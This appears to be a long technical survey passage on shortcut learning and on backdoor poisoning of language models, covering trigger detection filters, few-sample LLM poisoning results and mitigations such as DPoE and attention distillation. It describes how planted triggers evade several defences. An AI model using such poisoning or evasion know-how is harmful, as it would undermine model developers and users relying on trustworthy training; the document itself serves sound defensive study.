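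The objection matters more if someone later trains a new classifier on the debiased model's representations, because the classifier can easily relearn the shortcut if the new data contain it. Softened targets correct predictions for one task, and the evidence does not suggest that they make a model free of shortcuts in general.

In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) examine three debiasing strategies and question the common hope that a model pushed away from spurious features will learn useful ones instead. That hope may well be misplaced when the data contain several shortcuts, since a student that can no longer rely on word overlap might turn to negation words.

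### Newer methods and larger models

*DBR*, from 2025, is one of the more recent methods compared directly with softened targets, and it does not use distillation. It hides the three most important words of an example with a probability equal to the example's shortcut degree, then penalizes the model if its prediction differs between the original and masked versions. The results are BERT-base accuracy in per cent.

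| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric v2 | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.5 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 63.1 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| Confidence regularization (copied) | 83.9 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 66.1 | 89.0 | 43.0 |
| SoftLE (copied) | 81.2 | 68.1 | 87.5 | 66.9 | – | – |
| *DBR* | 84.5 | 68.6 | 86.4 | 66.4 | 90.7 | 41.8 |

Masking preserves accuracy on MNLI and QQP better than softened targets do, although the results for softened targets are copied. The methods perform about equally on the out-of-distribution sets. The paper claims the best HANS result, but another method in its table scores 68.7%, and its figure for confidence regularization is lower than the 69.1% reported in that method's original paper.

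The gain on HANS may also be partly due to longer training. DBR's model trained for twelve epochs. Its baseline may well be SoftLE's ordinary model, which trained for only five, because the two have identical MNLI and HANS scores. According to *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, training for more than ten epochs at DBR's learning rate improves HANS accuracy even without debiasing.

Researchers still use BERT for this work in 2026. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) trains BERT-base on MNLI and compares its method with two versions of product of experts and a method that gives extra weight to examples an earlier model got wrong. It does not compare against softened targets.

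No evaluation of softened targets on a current large language model appears to have been published. The SoftLE paper uses "large language models" to mean BERT and RoBERTa, and *DBR* leaves newer models such as Llama 2 to future work. The results above therefore provide little evidence about whether the method would help a model thousands of times larger.

Making a model larger does not seem to stop it from using shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of large models that receive a few worked examples in the prompt instead of further training. These models also use negation words and word overlap as shortcuts in natural language inference. Several of the studies found that larger models are more prone to shortcuts, possibly because they are better at picking up patterns from the examples, including accidental ones. The review covers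 models available by 2024.

Softened targets cannot correct a shortcut that comes from the prompt, because prompting does not change a model's parameters. Someone could use them when fine-tuning a large model as a classifier, but the model may already be good enough at the task that a few thousand balanced examples would help more than a second round of training. The PAWS experiment suggests this even for BERT.

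### How to evaluate a debiased model

Anyone using these methods should train every model several times, because accuracy on familiar data does not show how much the other results vary. In Mendelson and Belinkov's re-implementation, ordinary BERT's accuracy on one part of HANS had a standard deviation of 18.8 points, so even an average of five runs is uncertain by about 8 points. The baseline and the debiased model should also have the same classifier, learning rate and number of epochs.

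Papers should report results separately for each class. On HANS, a score of 60% could mean 100% on entailments and 20% on non-entailments, or 60% on both, and only the second shows that the model no longer follows the overlap rule. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports the two classes separately. *Peel, Don't Whack* does the same and also gives the worst result among the six combinations of class and kind of overlap.

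HANS accuracy can also be misleading for softened models, because the evaluation has to merge neutral and contradiction predictions into non-entailment. For example, a student might give entailment 0.45, neutral 0.30 and contradiction 0.25. If we take the most probable label first, the answer is entailment. If we add the neutral and contradiction probabilities first, the answer is non-entailment, with 0.55. Under the second rule, softer predictions can raise accuracy on non-entailed pairs even if the student ranks the three labels as before. Evaluations should therefore state the rule and use the same one for every model.

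Training two extra students, one by plain self-distillation and one with shuffled scores, would test whether the shortcut score has any effect. Both can reuse the existing teacher, so the extra compute is moderate. It would be better to shuffle the scores within each label than across the whole dataset. If contradictions have higher scores than entailments on average, shuffling across the dataset also changes how much each label is softened, and the control no longer isolates the effect of choosing the right examples.

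Settings should not be chosen on the out-of-distribution data used for the final result. He, Deng and colleagues tried five confidence thresholds for SoftLE and kept 0.88 for FEVER and 0.90 for MNLI because these gave the best debiasing effect. If they measured that effect on FEVER-Symmetric and HANS, the published scores on those sets are somewhat too high. A method's sensitivity to its settings is also informative, and *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) uses it as one criterion for comparing seven methods on image data.

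No substitute for such tuning is perfect. Where earlier work offered no settings, Mendelson and Belinkov chose them by in-distribution accuracy, which keeps the test fair but may favour a model that uses the shortcut. Utama and colleagues left learned-mixin's penalty at its default value, which may have disadvantaged that method. If two out-of-distribution sets test the same cue with different sentences, one can tune on the first and report results on the second.

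Finally, the tests should cover shortcuts that the method did not target. *Peel, Don't Whack* uses a suite with 3,000 pairs for each of six shortcuts (negation, position, biblical style and three kinds of overlap) and reports the lowest of the six scores. It also rewrites MNLI pairs and measures how often the model's prediction flips. A rewrite is kept only if, among other conditions, a second, larger model still gives the original label a probability of at least 0.5. The flip rate can expose a cue that has no test set, but only if the rewriting happens to change that cue and the larger model does not also rely on it.

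## Finding a planted trigger in the training data

A backdoor works only if the trigger appears with the chosen label often enough in training for the model to learn the connection. Poisoning the data therefore leaves a correlation that a defender can look for. The quotation mark that Du and colleagues planted in about 13,000 of MNLI's entailment hypotheses is an easy case because it occurs almost nowhere else.

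### The trace in the word counts

LMI, the statistic that LTGR uses to rank words, shows the trace clearly. It is simplest here to count examples instead of word occurrences, since the mark appears once in each. About 3.3% of all training examples contain the mark and have the label "entailment", and the label is three times as common among examples with the mark as in the whole dataset. The LMI is therefore

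$$0.0333 \times \ln\frac{1}{1/3} \approx 0.037$$

For comparison, if a hypothetical natural cue occurs in 10% of examples and 45% of those examples are contradictions, its LMI with contradiction is $0.045 \times \ln(0.45/0.333)$, or about 0.014.

He and colleagues use a z-score, which measures how far an association exceeds what chance would produce. For a feature $a$ and a label $y$ it is

$$z = \frac{\hat p(y\mid a) - p(y)}{\sqrt{p(y)\,(1-p(y))/n}}$$

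where $\hat p(y\mid a)$ is the label's share among the examples with the feature, $p(y)$ its share in the whole training set, and $n$ the number of examples with the feature. The denominator is the typical size of a chance difference if the feature and the label were unrelated. For the quotation mark, the formula gives $0.667/\sqrt{0.222/13{,}090} \approx 162$. For the natural cue, it gives $0.117/\sqrt{0.222/39{,}270} \approx 49$.

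| Feature | Examples with it | Share with the associated label | LMI | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation mark | 13,090 | 100% | 0.037 | 162 |
| Natural cue | 39,270 | 45% | 0.014 | 49 |
| Trigger in fewer examples | 1,200 | 100% | 0.003 | 49 |
| Trigger in very few examples | 250 | 100% | 0.0007 | 22 |

Both statistics rank the quotation mark first, but neither has a natural cut-off. The second row is an ordinary cue, yet its z-score of 49 is far beyond what chance could produce. The z-score also grows with the square root of $n$. If MNLI were ten times as large with the same proportions, the natural cue would score 155, almost as much as the quotation mark does now. A defender can therefore only look for features that stand out from the others in the same dataset.

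The trigger soon stops standing out as the attacker poisons fewer examples. A trigger in 1,200 examples, 0.3% of the training set, has the same z-score as the natural cue. LMI gives more weight to frequency, so it ranks the natural cue above the trigger once the number of poisoned examples falls below about 4,800.

### The z-score defence

He and colleagues use the z-score to filter the training data. They compute it for every word and label, list the words whose scores are more than 18 standard deviations from the average z-score, and delete the training examples in which a listed word occurs with the associated label. They then train a model on the remaining examples.

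A second version uses grammatical features. A parser turns each sentence into a tree, and each feature is a path from the top of the tree to a part of speech, for example from the sentence through a noun phrase to an adverb. The combined filter applies the tree version and then the word version. None of these filters needs a trained model or a set of clean examples.

The tests use BERT, with 20% of the training data poisoned and given flipped labels. The four datasets are SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews, 67,349 examples), OLID (offensive language, 11,916), AG News (news topics, 108,000) and QNLI (a two-label inference task, 100,000). The attacks insert a few rare words or a fixed sentence, or rewrite the whole text in an unusual sentence structure. He and colleagues define the false acceptance rate as the share of poisoned examples that the filter keeps, and the false rejection rate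 as the share of clean examples that it deletes. The table gives both as percentages, in that order.

| Dataset | Trigger | Word filter: missed / clean deleted | Combined filter: missed / clean deleted | Attack success after combined filter | Attack success without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Rare words | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 16.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| | Sentence | 0.0 / 24.6 | 0.0 / 25.3 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
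| | Structure | 1.2 / 26.5 | 0.5 / 26.5 | 29.7 | 16.9 |
| OLID | Rare words | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 15.5 | 32.8 | 32.6 |
| | Sentence | 0.0 / 3.9 | 0.0 / 29.1 | 37.1 | 38.5 |
| | Structure | 1.2 / 1.1 | 1.2 / 24.1 | 59.3 | 59.0 |
| AG News | Rare words | 0.0 / 3.6 | 0.0 / 37.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| | Sentence | 0.0 / 5.5 | 0.0 / 16.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| | Structure | 25.9 / 12.1 | 7.2 / 32.1 | 99.5 | 4.1 |
| QNLI | Rare words | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 22.4 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
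| | Sentence | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 3.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| | Structure | 0.5 / 2.9 | 0.5 / 10.2 | 19.1 | 3.9 |

The last column shows the lowest attack success that a defence can reasonably reach. On OLID, for instance, a model trained on clean data already mislabels about a third of the offensive posts with inserted rare words as "not offensive". Against inserted words and sentences, the filter finds every poisoned example and brings attack success down to roughly the level in the last column. Without a defence, attack success is between 95.9% and 100% in all twelve cases.

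The filters also delete clean examples. When the trigger is a sentence, the word filter deletes about a quarter of the clean film reviews in SST-2 but only 0.3% of the clean QNLI examples. This is probably because the SST-2 trigger, "I watched this movie", uses words that are common in film reviews, while the QNLI trigger was an unrelated proverb. The combined filter deletes up to 37.6% of the clean examples, because clean and poisoned texts share many of the same grammatical paths. Even so, when He and colleagues applied the combined filter to unpoisoned training sets, accuracy on normal test data changed by at most 0.7 points.

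Choosing the right unit to count matters more than choosing a sophisticated one. Pairs of neighbouring words carry more information than single words, but a filter based on pairs left attack success at 100% for the rare-word trigger on SST-2 and QNLI. The attack inserts the words at random positions, so their neighbours keep changing and no single pair becomes frequent. Common trigger words did not defeat the single-word filter, because with 20% of the data poisoned, even a frequent word becomes strongly tied to one label.

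He and colleagues consider it an advantage that a defender needs no poisoned data to tune the cut-off. However, they chose 18 standard deviations based on preliminary experiments, then checked the value against one of the attacks they evaluate. This cut-off may not suit a different attack or a much smaller share of poisoned data.

### Why a few missed examples are enough

The combined filter removes about 93% of the restructured texts in AG News, but the attack still succeeds 99.5% of the time. The filter misses roughly 1,560 examples (7.2%), which is evidently enough for BERT to learn the trigger.

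He and colleagues also tried lower poisoning rates with the word filter and the structural trigger. The fifth column below shows the approximate number of poisoned examples left after filtering, calculated from their rates and the dataset sizes.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Attack success, no defence | Poison missed | Examples left | Attack success after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1% | 75.6 | 17.1% | 115 | 38.2 |
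| | 5% | 91.1 | 0.7% | 24 | 20.8 |
| | 10% | 93.4 | 0.5% | 34 | 23.9 |
| | 20% | 95.9 | 1.2% | 162 | 37.3 |
| QNLI | 1% | 87.1 | 0.4% | 4 | 4.4 |
| | 5% | 96.2 | 0.7% | 35 | 5.3 |
| | 10% | 98.0 | 0.5% | 50 | 7.2 |
| | 20% | 99.1 | 0.5% | 100 | 19.6 |

Remaining attack success follows the number of poisoned examples left much better than the share that the filter missed. On SST-2, missing 17.1% of a small attack does about as much damage as missing 1.2% of a large one. (The paper prints the same error rates for both datasets at 5% and at 10%, including the share of clean data deleted, so some of these figures may be a copying error. The pattern also holds in the other rows.)

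A better model can be more vulnerable to the poisoned examples that remain after filtering. On the same filtered QNLI data, with around 100 poisoned examples left, the attack success rate was 19.1% for BERT-base, 60.3% for RoBERTa-base and 51.7% for RoBERTa-large.

Backdoor attacks on large language models also depend on the absolute number of poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a trigger phrase that made them produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In fine-tuning experiments, where the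 trigger made a model comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share.

Any defence that relies on counting gets weaker as the dataset grows. The number of poisoned examples need not grow with the dataset, so the trigger's z-score stays the same while the scores of natural cues keep rising. The lowest poisoning rate in tests of the z-score filter is 1%, thousands of times the rate in the training data of the largest of these models.

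### What word importance and confidence add

LTGR's word importances can help show whether the model uses a feature, which a count cannot do. The quotation mark entered the head of the entailment list, and it was also the most important word in the triggered examples that Du and colleagues display. A feature tied to a label is a stronger suspect if it also dominates the model's predictions.

A poisoned example should also get a shortcut degree near 1 if the model learns the mark in the first epoch and keeps relying on it. But Du and colleagues report no detection rate, so we don't know how many poisoned or clean examples score high. Many clean examples probably do, since just over half of the ordinary MNLI examples already have a head word among their two most important words. If a defender flagged that many examples, including all 13,000 poisoned ones, only about 6.5% of the flagged examples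 would be poisoned.

The score is therefore suited to softening targets, where a false alarm does little harm, but not to deleting data. The ranked list of words may be more useful than the score for detection, since a person reading it would notice an odd punctuation mark at the top.

Unusually high confidence is a weaker sign of a planted trigger. Du and colleagues point to a rise in confidence, but they base this on only three examples, and confidence falls in one of them. Ordinary shortcut examples also get confidences close to 1, so high confidence doesn't distinguish them from examples with a planted trigger.

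### Loss, fluency and clustering

How quickly a model learns an example may also help identify poisoned data, but poisoned examples can seem harder to learn than clean ones early in training and easier later. An example with a flipped label contradicts the rest of the data, so its loss should be high at first. Once the model has learned the trigger, the loss should fall below that of clean examples, because the trigger always predicts the label.

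*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that treats a high loss as suspicious, using a language model trained for two epochs on poisoned data. The filter's AUROC on three tasks was 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000. AUROC is the probability that a random poisoned example ranks as more suspicious than a random clean one, and 0.5 is guessing, so the filter ranked nearly every poisoned example below the clean ones. Flagging low losses instead would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, and the paper acknowledges that poisoned examples tend to have a low loss. However, a defender has to choose in advance whether to flag high or low losses, and examples with a natural shortcut also typically have a low loss.

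Fluency can be misleading in the same way. An inserted rare word should make a text less predictable to a language model, so some filters remove texts with high perplexity, a measure of unpredictability. But in the same tests, the poisoned inputs had lower median perplexity than the clean ones on all three tasks. He et al. tried ONION, a related defence that deletes individual words that make a text less fluent, but average attack success stayed above 98% on every dataset.

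To find poisoned examples by clustering, a defender trains a model on the suspect data, records its internal representation of each example, and splits the examples into groups. Poisoned examples should look different from clean ones inside the model because they reach the chosen label through the trigger rather than their content. How well this works depends on the dataset and the poisoning rate. In tests by He and colleagues, clustering missed 0.7% of the poisoned examples with the structural trigger on SST-2 but 99.2% of those on AG News. On QNLI with the same trigger, it missed 2.6% at a poisoning rate of 20%, 24.7% at 10%, and nearly all at 5% and 1%, because a small number of poisoned examples doesn't form a visible group.

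### Whether a trigger differs from a natural feature

All these signals have exceptions, which may be unavoidable. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that a defender cannot distinguish a trigger from a natural feature using the data alone, without making assumptions about one or the other.

Their first example is a planted feature that looks natural. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image dataset, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these pictures became more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something other than a cat. Cats with hats are unusual but plausible, and every label is correct, so it is unclear why a detector should flag them.

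The second example is a backdoor by most definitions, but it involves no poisoning. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary classifier label the picture "tennis ball". The word "not" in MNLI is similar, since anyone who knows the pattern can push a classifier towards "contradiction" by adding a negation.

A strong association between a word and a label doesn't show whether the word is a planted trigger. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the related point that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, because whether a feature is relevant depends on the task. A table of words and labels doesn't include the task or what the writer of the examples intended.

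Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume and describe how each assumption can fail:

| Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples are separable in the model's internal representations | An attacker who knows the defence can make them overlap |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as being small | The hat is large but looks natural |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean data | Clean-label examples can improve it |
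| The features needed for the task occur in more examples than an attacker can poison | Many useful features are rare |

The z-score filter assumes that the trigger is among the features someone chose to count, and that its association with a label is more extreme than any natural one. He et al. acknowledge the first assumption when they say that defenders may need new features for new attacks.

The argument rules out a detector that works on every dataset without outside knowledge, but detection may still be possible in some cases. The argument rests on examples instead of a formal proof, and those examples show only that some triggers look natural. An attacker who wants a reliable backdoor also needs a strong association, which limits how well the backdoor can hide. Even with a list of suspicious features, someone has to judge which of them belong in the data.

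Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. To define strength, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average output for the correct training label on examples with feature $\phi$, when the model has trained on exactly $k$ other examples with it. The strength is the effect of adding one more:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

The justification is that a successful attack makes the model give triggered inputs the chosen label, which it would not do without the poisoned examples. So $g_\phi$ is low at $g_\phi(0)$ and high when all the poisoned examples are included, and it must rise steeply somewhere in between. A natural feature that is stronger still would make a better backdoor, and a defender would have no reason to prefer removing the planted one.

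To measure strength without knowing the trigger, the method trains many models on random halves of the data and estimates how much each training example affects the models' output on every other example. Poisoned examples should form a group whose members strongly support one another. A search procedure looks for such groups and scores each example by how often it appears in them.

In eight attacks on image classifiers, the undefended models classified between 11% and 76% of the triggered images correctly. Removing the highest-scoring tenth of the data (a fifth in one case) and retraining raised this to between 83% and 85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An older defence based on the third assumption in the table did slightly better in six of the eight cases. The new method was clearly better in only one, a clean-label attack, where it scored 84.7% and the older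 defence scored 71.3%.

One test shows how the new assumption can fail. When a flipped-label attack poisoned 5% of the images, a random half of the data already contained more than enough triggered images, so adding another changed almost nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. Using random subsets of 30% fixed this. But Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which images contained the trigger, information a defender would not have.

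The method takes too much computation for most uses, since each setting required 100,000 trained models. At the speed reported for SoftLE, training BERT that many times on half of MNLI would take one GPU about 20 years.

### Searching the training data of language models

Recent work looks for cheaper signals in the data used to fine-tune language models. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score every example separately, so the method does not need poisoned examples to form a cluster. For each example they compute the gradient of the loss for the weights of the model's output layer. This gradient is a matrix, and its singular values measure how much of it points in each of several independent directions. They keep the 16 largest, rescale them to shares $p_j$ that add up to one, and compute the entropy:

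$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \ln p_j$$

The result is 0 if the whole gradient points in one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over all 16. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher, because the model has to learn both the normal task and the response to the trigger from them. The method sets the threshold in the dip between the low and high scores, or at 0.7 if there is no clear dip.

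They tested it on Llama-2-7B, an open language model from 2023, with four question-answering datasets, four kinds of trigger and 10% poisoning. One trigger was a writing style, which He and colleagues had not tested. The filter found every poisoned example, and attack success after retraining was 0% in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. On the WebQA dataset, its F1 was only 70 to 73 because nearly half of the examples it flagged were clean, and it deleted roughly 8% to 10% of the clean data. GraCeFul, an earlier method that clusters gradients, missed about 11% of the poisoned examples in WebQA but flagged almost no clean ones, and attack success still fell to zero. WebQA is small, so the missed examples may have been too few to matter.

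Answer length could explain part of GradSentry's success. The output layer's gradient sums one term for each word or word piece in the answer, and each term points in a single direction. A one-word answer therefore scores close to 0, while a longer answer can score higher. Every attack in these tests added the same text, including a link, to the answer, which made the poisoned answers longer. The method may be less effective against an attack that replaces one short answer with another. It could not work on the output layer of an ordinary MNLI classifier, where the answer is a single label and every example would score 0.

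Other filters do much worse against less obvious poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors and a language model that judged each training example for quality and safety. Most set-ups found none of the poisoned examples, and the best reached an F1 of 0.378. The attack was based on topics, so the poisoned examples may have contained no odd words or awkward phrases.

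A planted trigger is easier to find in the training data once someone has seen the backdoor at work. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) starts from a prompt that produces the unwanted behaviour and traces it back to the training examples that caused it. Its test added a trigger to 5% of a sample of 5,000 fine-tuning examples. A method based on the model's internal representations identified the poisoned examples with almost 100% precision, while attribution methods based on ordinary gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. This approach helps after an incident, but a defender who has not yet seen the trigger has no prompt to start from.

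Sometimes the defender has no training data to search, because the attacker deleted it or the model's developer never published it. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a benchmark for this situation, in which the defender has the model's weights but neither its data nor a clean model for comparison. Some of its backdoored models gave unusual results on truthfulness tests and became easier to jailbreak, even without the trigger. Such side effects can raise suspicion about a model, but they do not identify the trigger.

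## Weakening or removing a planted trigger by distillation

A defender who cannot reliably find the poisoned examples can still try to train a model that depends less on the trigger. LTGR is a candidate because it softens the targets of suspicious examples without requiring the defender to know the trigger in advance.

### LTGR and the quotation mark

Du and colleagues tested LTGR on the quotation mark they had planted in 10% of MNLI's entailment hypotheses without changing the labels. They trained DistilBERT on the poisoned data once in the ordinary way and once with LTGR, then added the mark to every hypothesis in MNLI-hard. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

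| Test items | Ordinary training | LTGR |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI without the mark | 81.96 | 82.10 |
| Triggered entailments | 100.0 | 98.63 |
| Triggered contradictions | 0.0 | 30.45 |
| Triggered neutral pairs | 0.0 | 17.53 |

LTGR corrects the student's predictions on some triggered items without reducing accuracy on normal data. But the student still gets about 70% of the triggered contradictions and 82% of the triggered neutral pairs wrong, both worse than random guessing among three labels. DistilBERT trained with LTGR on unpoisoned data scores 73.63% on MNLI-hard, so the defence recovers roughly a third of the accuracy lost to the trigger.

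The paper reports accuracy on triggered items, not the attack success rate. The two measures differ because some wrong answers may be "neutral" or "contradiction" instead of "entailment". If the two classes are about equally large, attack success is at most 76% after LTGR, compared with 100% before.

One reason for the modest effect may be the teacher's confidence on triggered examples, since moderate scores barely soften very confident predictions. If the teacher gives entailment a probability of 0.998 and the other labels 0.001 each, the student's combined target is:

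| Shortcut degree | Entailment | Each other label | Odds of entailment over each other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 40 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 1.75 to 1 |

The scores of the poisoned examples are not in the paper. If many of them were near 0.5, their targets hardly changed.

A more basic problem is that the training data contain no contradiction or neutral pair with the planted mark. A student can fit the targets in any row of the table by giving the same answer whenever the mark is present, without using the sentences. Softening makes that answer less confident, but it is still "entailment". The student has to learn from other examples to use the sentences, and then do the same when the mark is present. The results suggest it does so only some of the time.

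Du and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and the mitigation partial. They tested one trigger, one poisoning rate and one small model. They did not compare LTGR with plain self-distillation or shuffled scores, so some of the improvement may come simply from training a second model on a teacher's predictions.

### Why softening cannot repair flipped labels

In the quotation-mark experiment, every poisoned example had a correct label. If the attacker instead added the mark to contradictions and relabeled them "entailment", LTGR would still train the student to prefer the wrong answer, because its loss includes the given label. Even at a shortcut degree of 1, LTGR's strongest setting, the combined target puts about 0.47 on the false label and only 0.27 on the correct one. With two labels instead of three, the false label gets 0.60 and the correct one 0.40.

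Confidence regularization removes the given label from the loss, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the teacher has already learned the false label from the poisoned data and softening its predictions never changes the ranking of the labels. At a shortcut degree of 1, the target is one third for each label, so the student learns nothing about the answer from the example. Deleting the example would achieve much the same with less effort. SoftLE is worse in this respect because it splits all the probability between the false label and the dummy class, leaving none for the correct label.

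### Denoised Product of Experts

A product of experts can handle false labels better, because another model in the product can fit them and the model that the defender wants to keep doesn't have to. *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to backdoors as Denoised Product of Experts (DPoE). DPoE has no teacher model, so it is not distillation, but it addresses the case in which softened targets fail.

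DPoE replaces the bias-only model with a "trigger-only" model, which consists of the first few layers of the main model's architecture. The defender does not need to know the trigger. The method relies on the assumption that a shallow model learns the trigger more easily than the real task. Both models train together on the combined prediction

$$\hat p = \text{softmax}(\log p + \beta \log b)$$

where $p$ is the main model's prediction, $b$ is the trigger-only model's prediction and $\beta$ controls the influence of the latter. After training, the defender keeps only the main model.

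Consider a positive film review that contains a trigger and has the false label "negative". The main model correctly gives "negative" a probability of only 0.10, while the trigger-only model gives it 0.99. With $\beta = 1$, the combined probability of "negative" is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.99}{0.10 \times 0.99 + 0.90 \times 0.01} \approx 0.92$$

The push on the main model's logit for "negative" is one minus this value, or 0.08, compared with 0.90 in ordinary training. With $\beta = 2$, it falls to about 0.001. Because the trigger-only model already predicts the false label, training barely moves the main model toward it.

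This protection is weak wherever the trigger-only model is unsure. The main model then learns from the false label almost as it would in ordinary training. The "denoised" part of DPoE is meant to limit this damage, and Liu and colleagues tried four existing techniques for it:

- R-Drop runs each example through the model twice, with different units randomly switched off, and penalizes differences between the two predictions.
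- Label smoothing makes every given label slightly less certain.
- Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second loss that treats the model's own prediction as the target and the given label as the prediction.
- Reweighting reduces the influence of examples on which the trigger-only model is very confident.

The defender also has to choose $\beta$ and the other settings without clean data. Liu and colleagues do this with two small sets from the poisoned training data. The first contains examples on which the trigger-only model is highly confident and the main model is not, so most of them should be poisoned. The second has the opposite pattern and should be mostly clean. A good setting gives the main model low accuracy on the first set and high accuracy on the second, measured against the given labels.

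Aiming for low accuracy on the suspicious set makes sense only if its labels are false. In clean-label poisoning the labels are correct, so this rule would favour a model that misclassifies those examples. The suspicious set could also include ordinary shortcut examples, which are correctly labelled too.

The main experiments train BERT-base to classify film-review sentiment (SST-2), offensive language (OffensEval) and news topics (AG News). The attacks add triggers to some of the training data and flip the labels of those examples. They poison 5% of the data when the trigger is an inserted word or sentence, and 20% when it is an unusual sentence structure or a mixture of all three types. Without a defence, the attacks succeed at least 95.8% of the time. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

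| Dataset | Trigger | Product of experts alone | DPoE with R-Drop | Model trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Rare words | 10.0 | 6.1 | 11.2 |
| | Sentence | 18.2 | 12.6 | 21.9 |
| | Structure | 29.1 | 23.0 | 25.2 |
| | Mixture | 28.4 | 12.7 | 20.6 |
| OffensEval | Rare words | 12.1 | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| | Sentence | 15.4 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| | Structure | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| | Mixture | 6.4 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
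| AG News | Rare words | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| | Sentence | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| | Structure | 12.7 | 11.3 | 5.2 |
| | Mixture | 9.7 | 10.1 | 2.1 |

The product of experts accounts for most of the reduction in attack success. Adding R-Drop lowers attack success further on the first two datasets, but on AG News it mainly raises clean accuracy, from an average of 90.4% to 92.7%. A model trained on clean data reaches 94.5%.

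When the trigger is an unusual sentence structure, DPoE with R-Drop reduces attack success to 11.3% on AG News with 20% poisoning, compared with 99.5% after the combined z-score filter, although the two figures come from different experiments. With mixed triggers, DPoE with R-Drop left attack success between 6% and 13% on the three datasets, compared with 33% to 50% for the best of four older defences.

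Some attack success rates are lower than those of a model trained without a trigger, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of extra robustness. The main model may instead have become biased against the chosen label when the trigger appears, as Clark and colleagues observed with an artificial cue. Attack success rates would not reveal this bias because they exclude triggered inputs whose correct label is the chosen one.

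None of the four denoising techniques is best in every setting. For the structural trigger on SST-2, attack success after denoising ranges from 14.7% with reweighting to 30.5% with symmetric cross-entropy. A defender who cannot measure attack success would not know which technique to choose.

The method also worked on Llama-2-7B. With R-Drop, attack success fell from 94–100% to 0–9% on OffensEval and from 92–100% to 7–20% on SST-2. Clean accuracy dropped by 0.5 to 3.5 points. The experiments cover only classification. At poisoning rates far below 5%, the shallow model may no longer learn the trigger before the main model does.

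### Repairing a model with a small clean dataset

DPoE requires the training data and a complete training run. Someone who downloads a finished model often has neither, and may have only a small set of clean examples. The simplest option is to fine-tune the model on these examples and hope that it stops responding to the trigger. *Neural Attention Distillation* (NAD; Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) adds a distillation step. It first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on the clean data, then uses this copy as the teacher and the original model as the student.

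NAD was designed for image classifiers, and its "attention" is not the attention mechanism in BERT. A layer in an image network produces many grids of numbers, called channels, each of which responds to a different kind of feature. NAD squares the values and adds them up across the channels, which gives a single map of where the layer is most active:

$$A(F) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i|^2$$

Here $F_i$ is the grid for channel $i$ and $C$ is the number of channels. The student trains on the clean examples with their labels and an additional penalty for differences between its maps and the teacher's:

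$$\mathcal{L} = H(y,p) + \beta\sum_{l}\left\lVert \frac{A(F_T^l)}{\lVert A(F_T^l)\rVert_2} - \frac{A(F_S^l)}{\lVert A(F_S^l)\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2$$

The sum runs over three points in the network, with $T$ marking the teacher and $S$ the student. Each map is divided by its length, so only the pattern of activity matters. If the teacher's map for two regions of an image is (4, 3) and the student's is (3, 4), the rescaled maps are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and the penalty is about 0.28. Doubling all the student's values would not change the penalty.

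In the main tests, NAD uses 5% of the training data and runs for ten epochs. Five of the six attacks use CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and the sixth, the reflection attack, uses traffic signs. The table shows attack success in per cent.

| Attack | Before | Fine-tuning only | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 100 | 17.2 | 4.8 |
| Trojan | 100 | 71.8 | 19.6 |
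| Blended-in pattern | 100.0 | 36.6 | 4.0 |
| Clean-label | 99.2 | 75.1 | 9.2 |
| Wave pattern | 99.9 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Reflection | 95.2 | 14.4 | 3.2 |
| Average | 99.0 | 37.4 | 7.2 |

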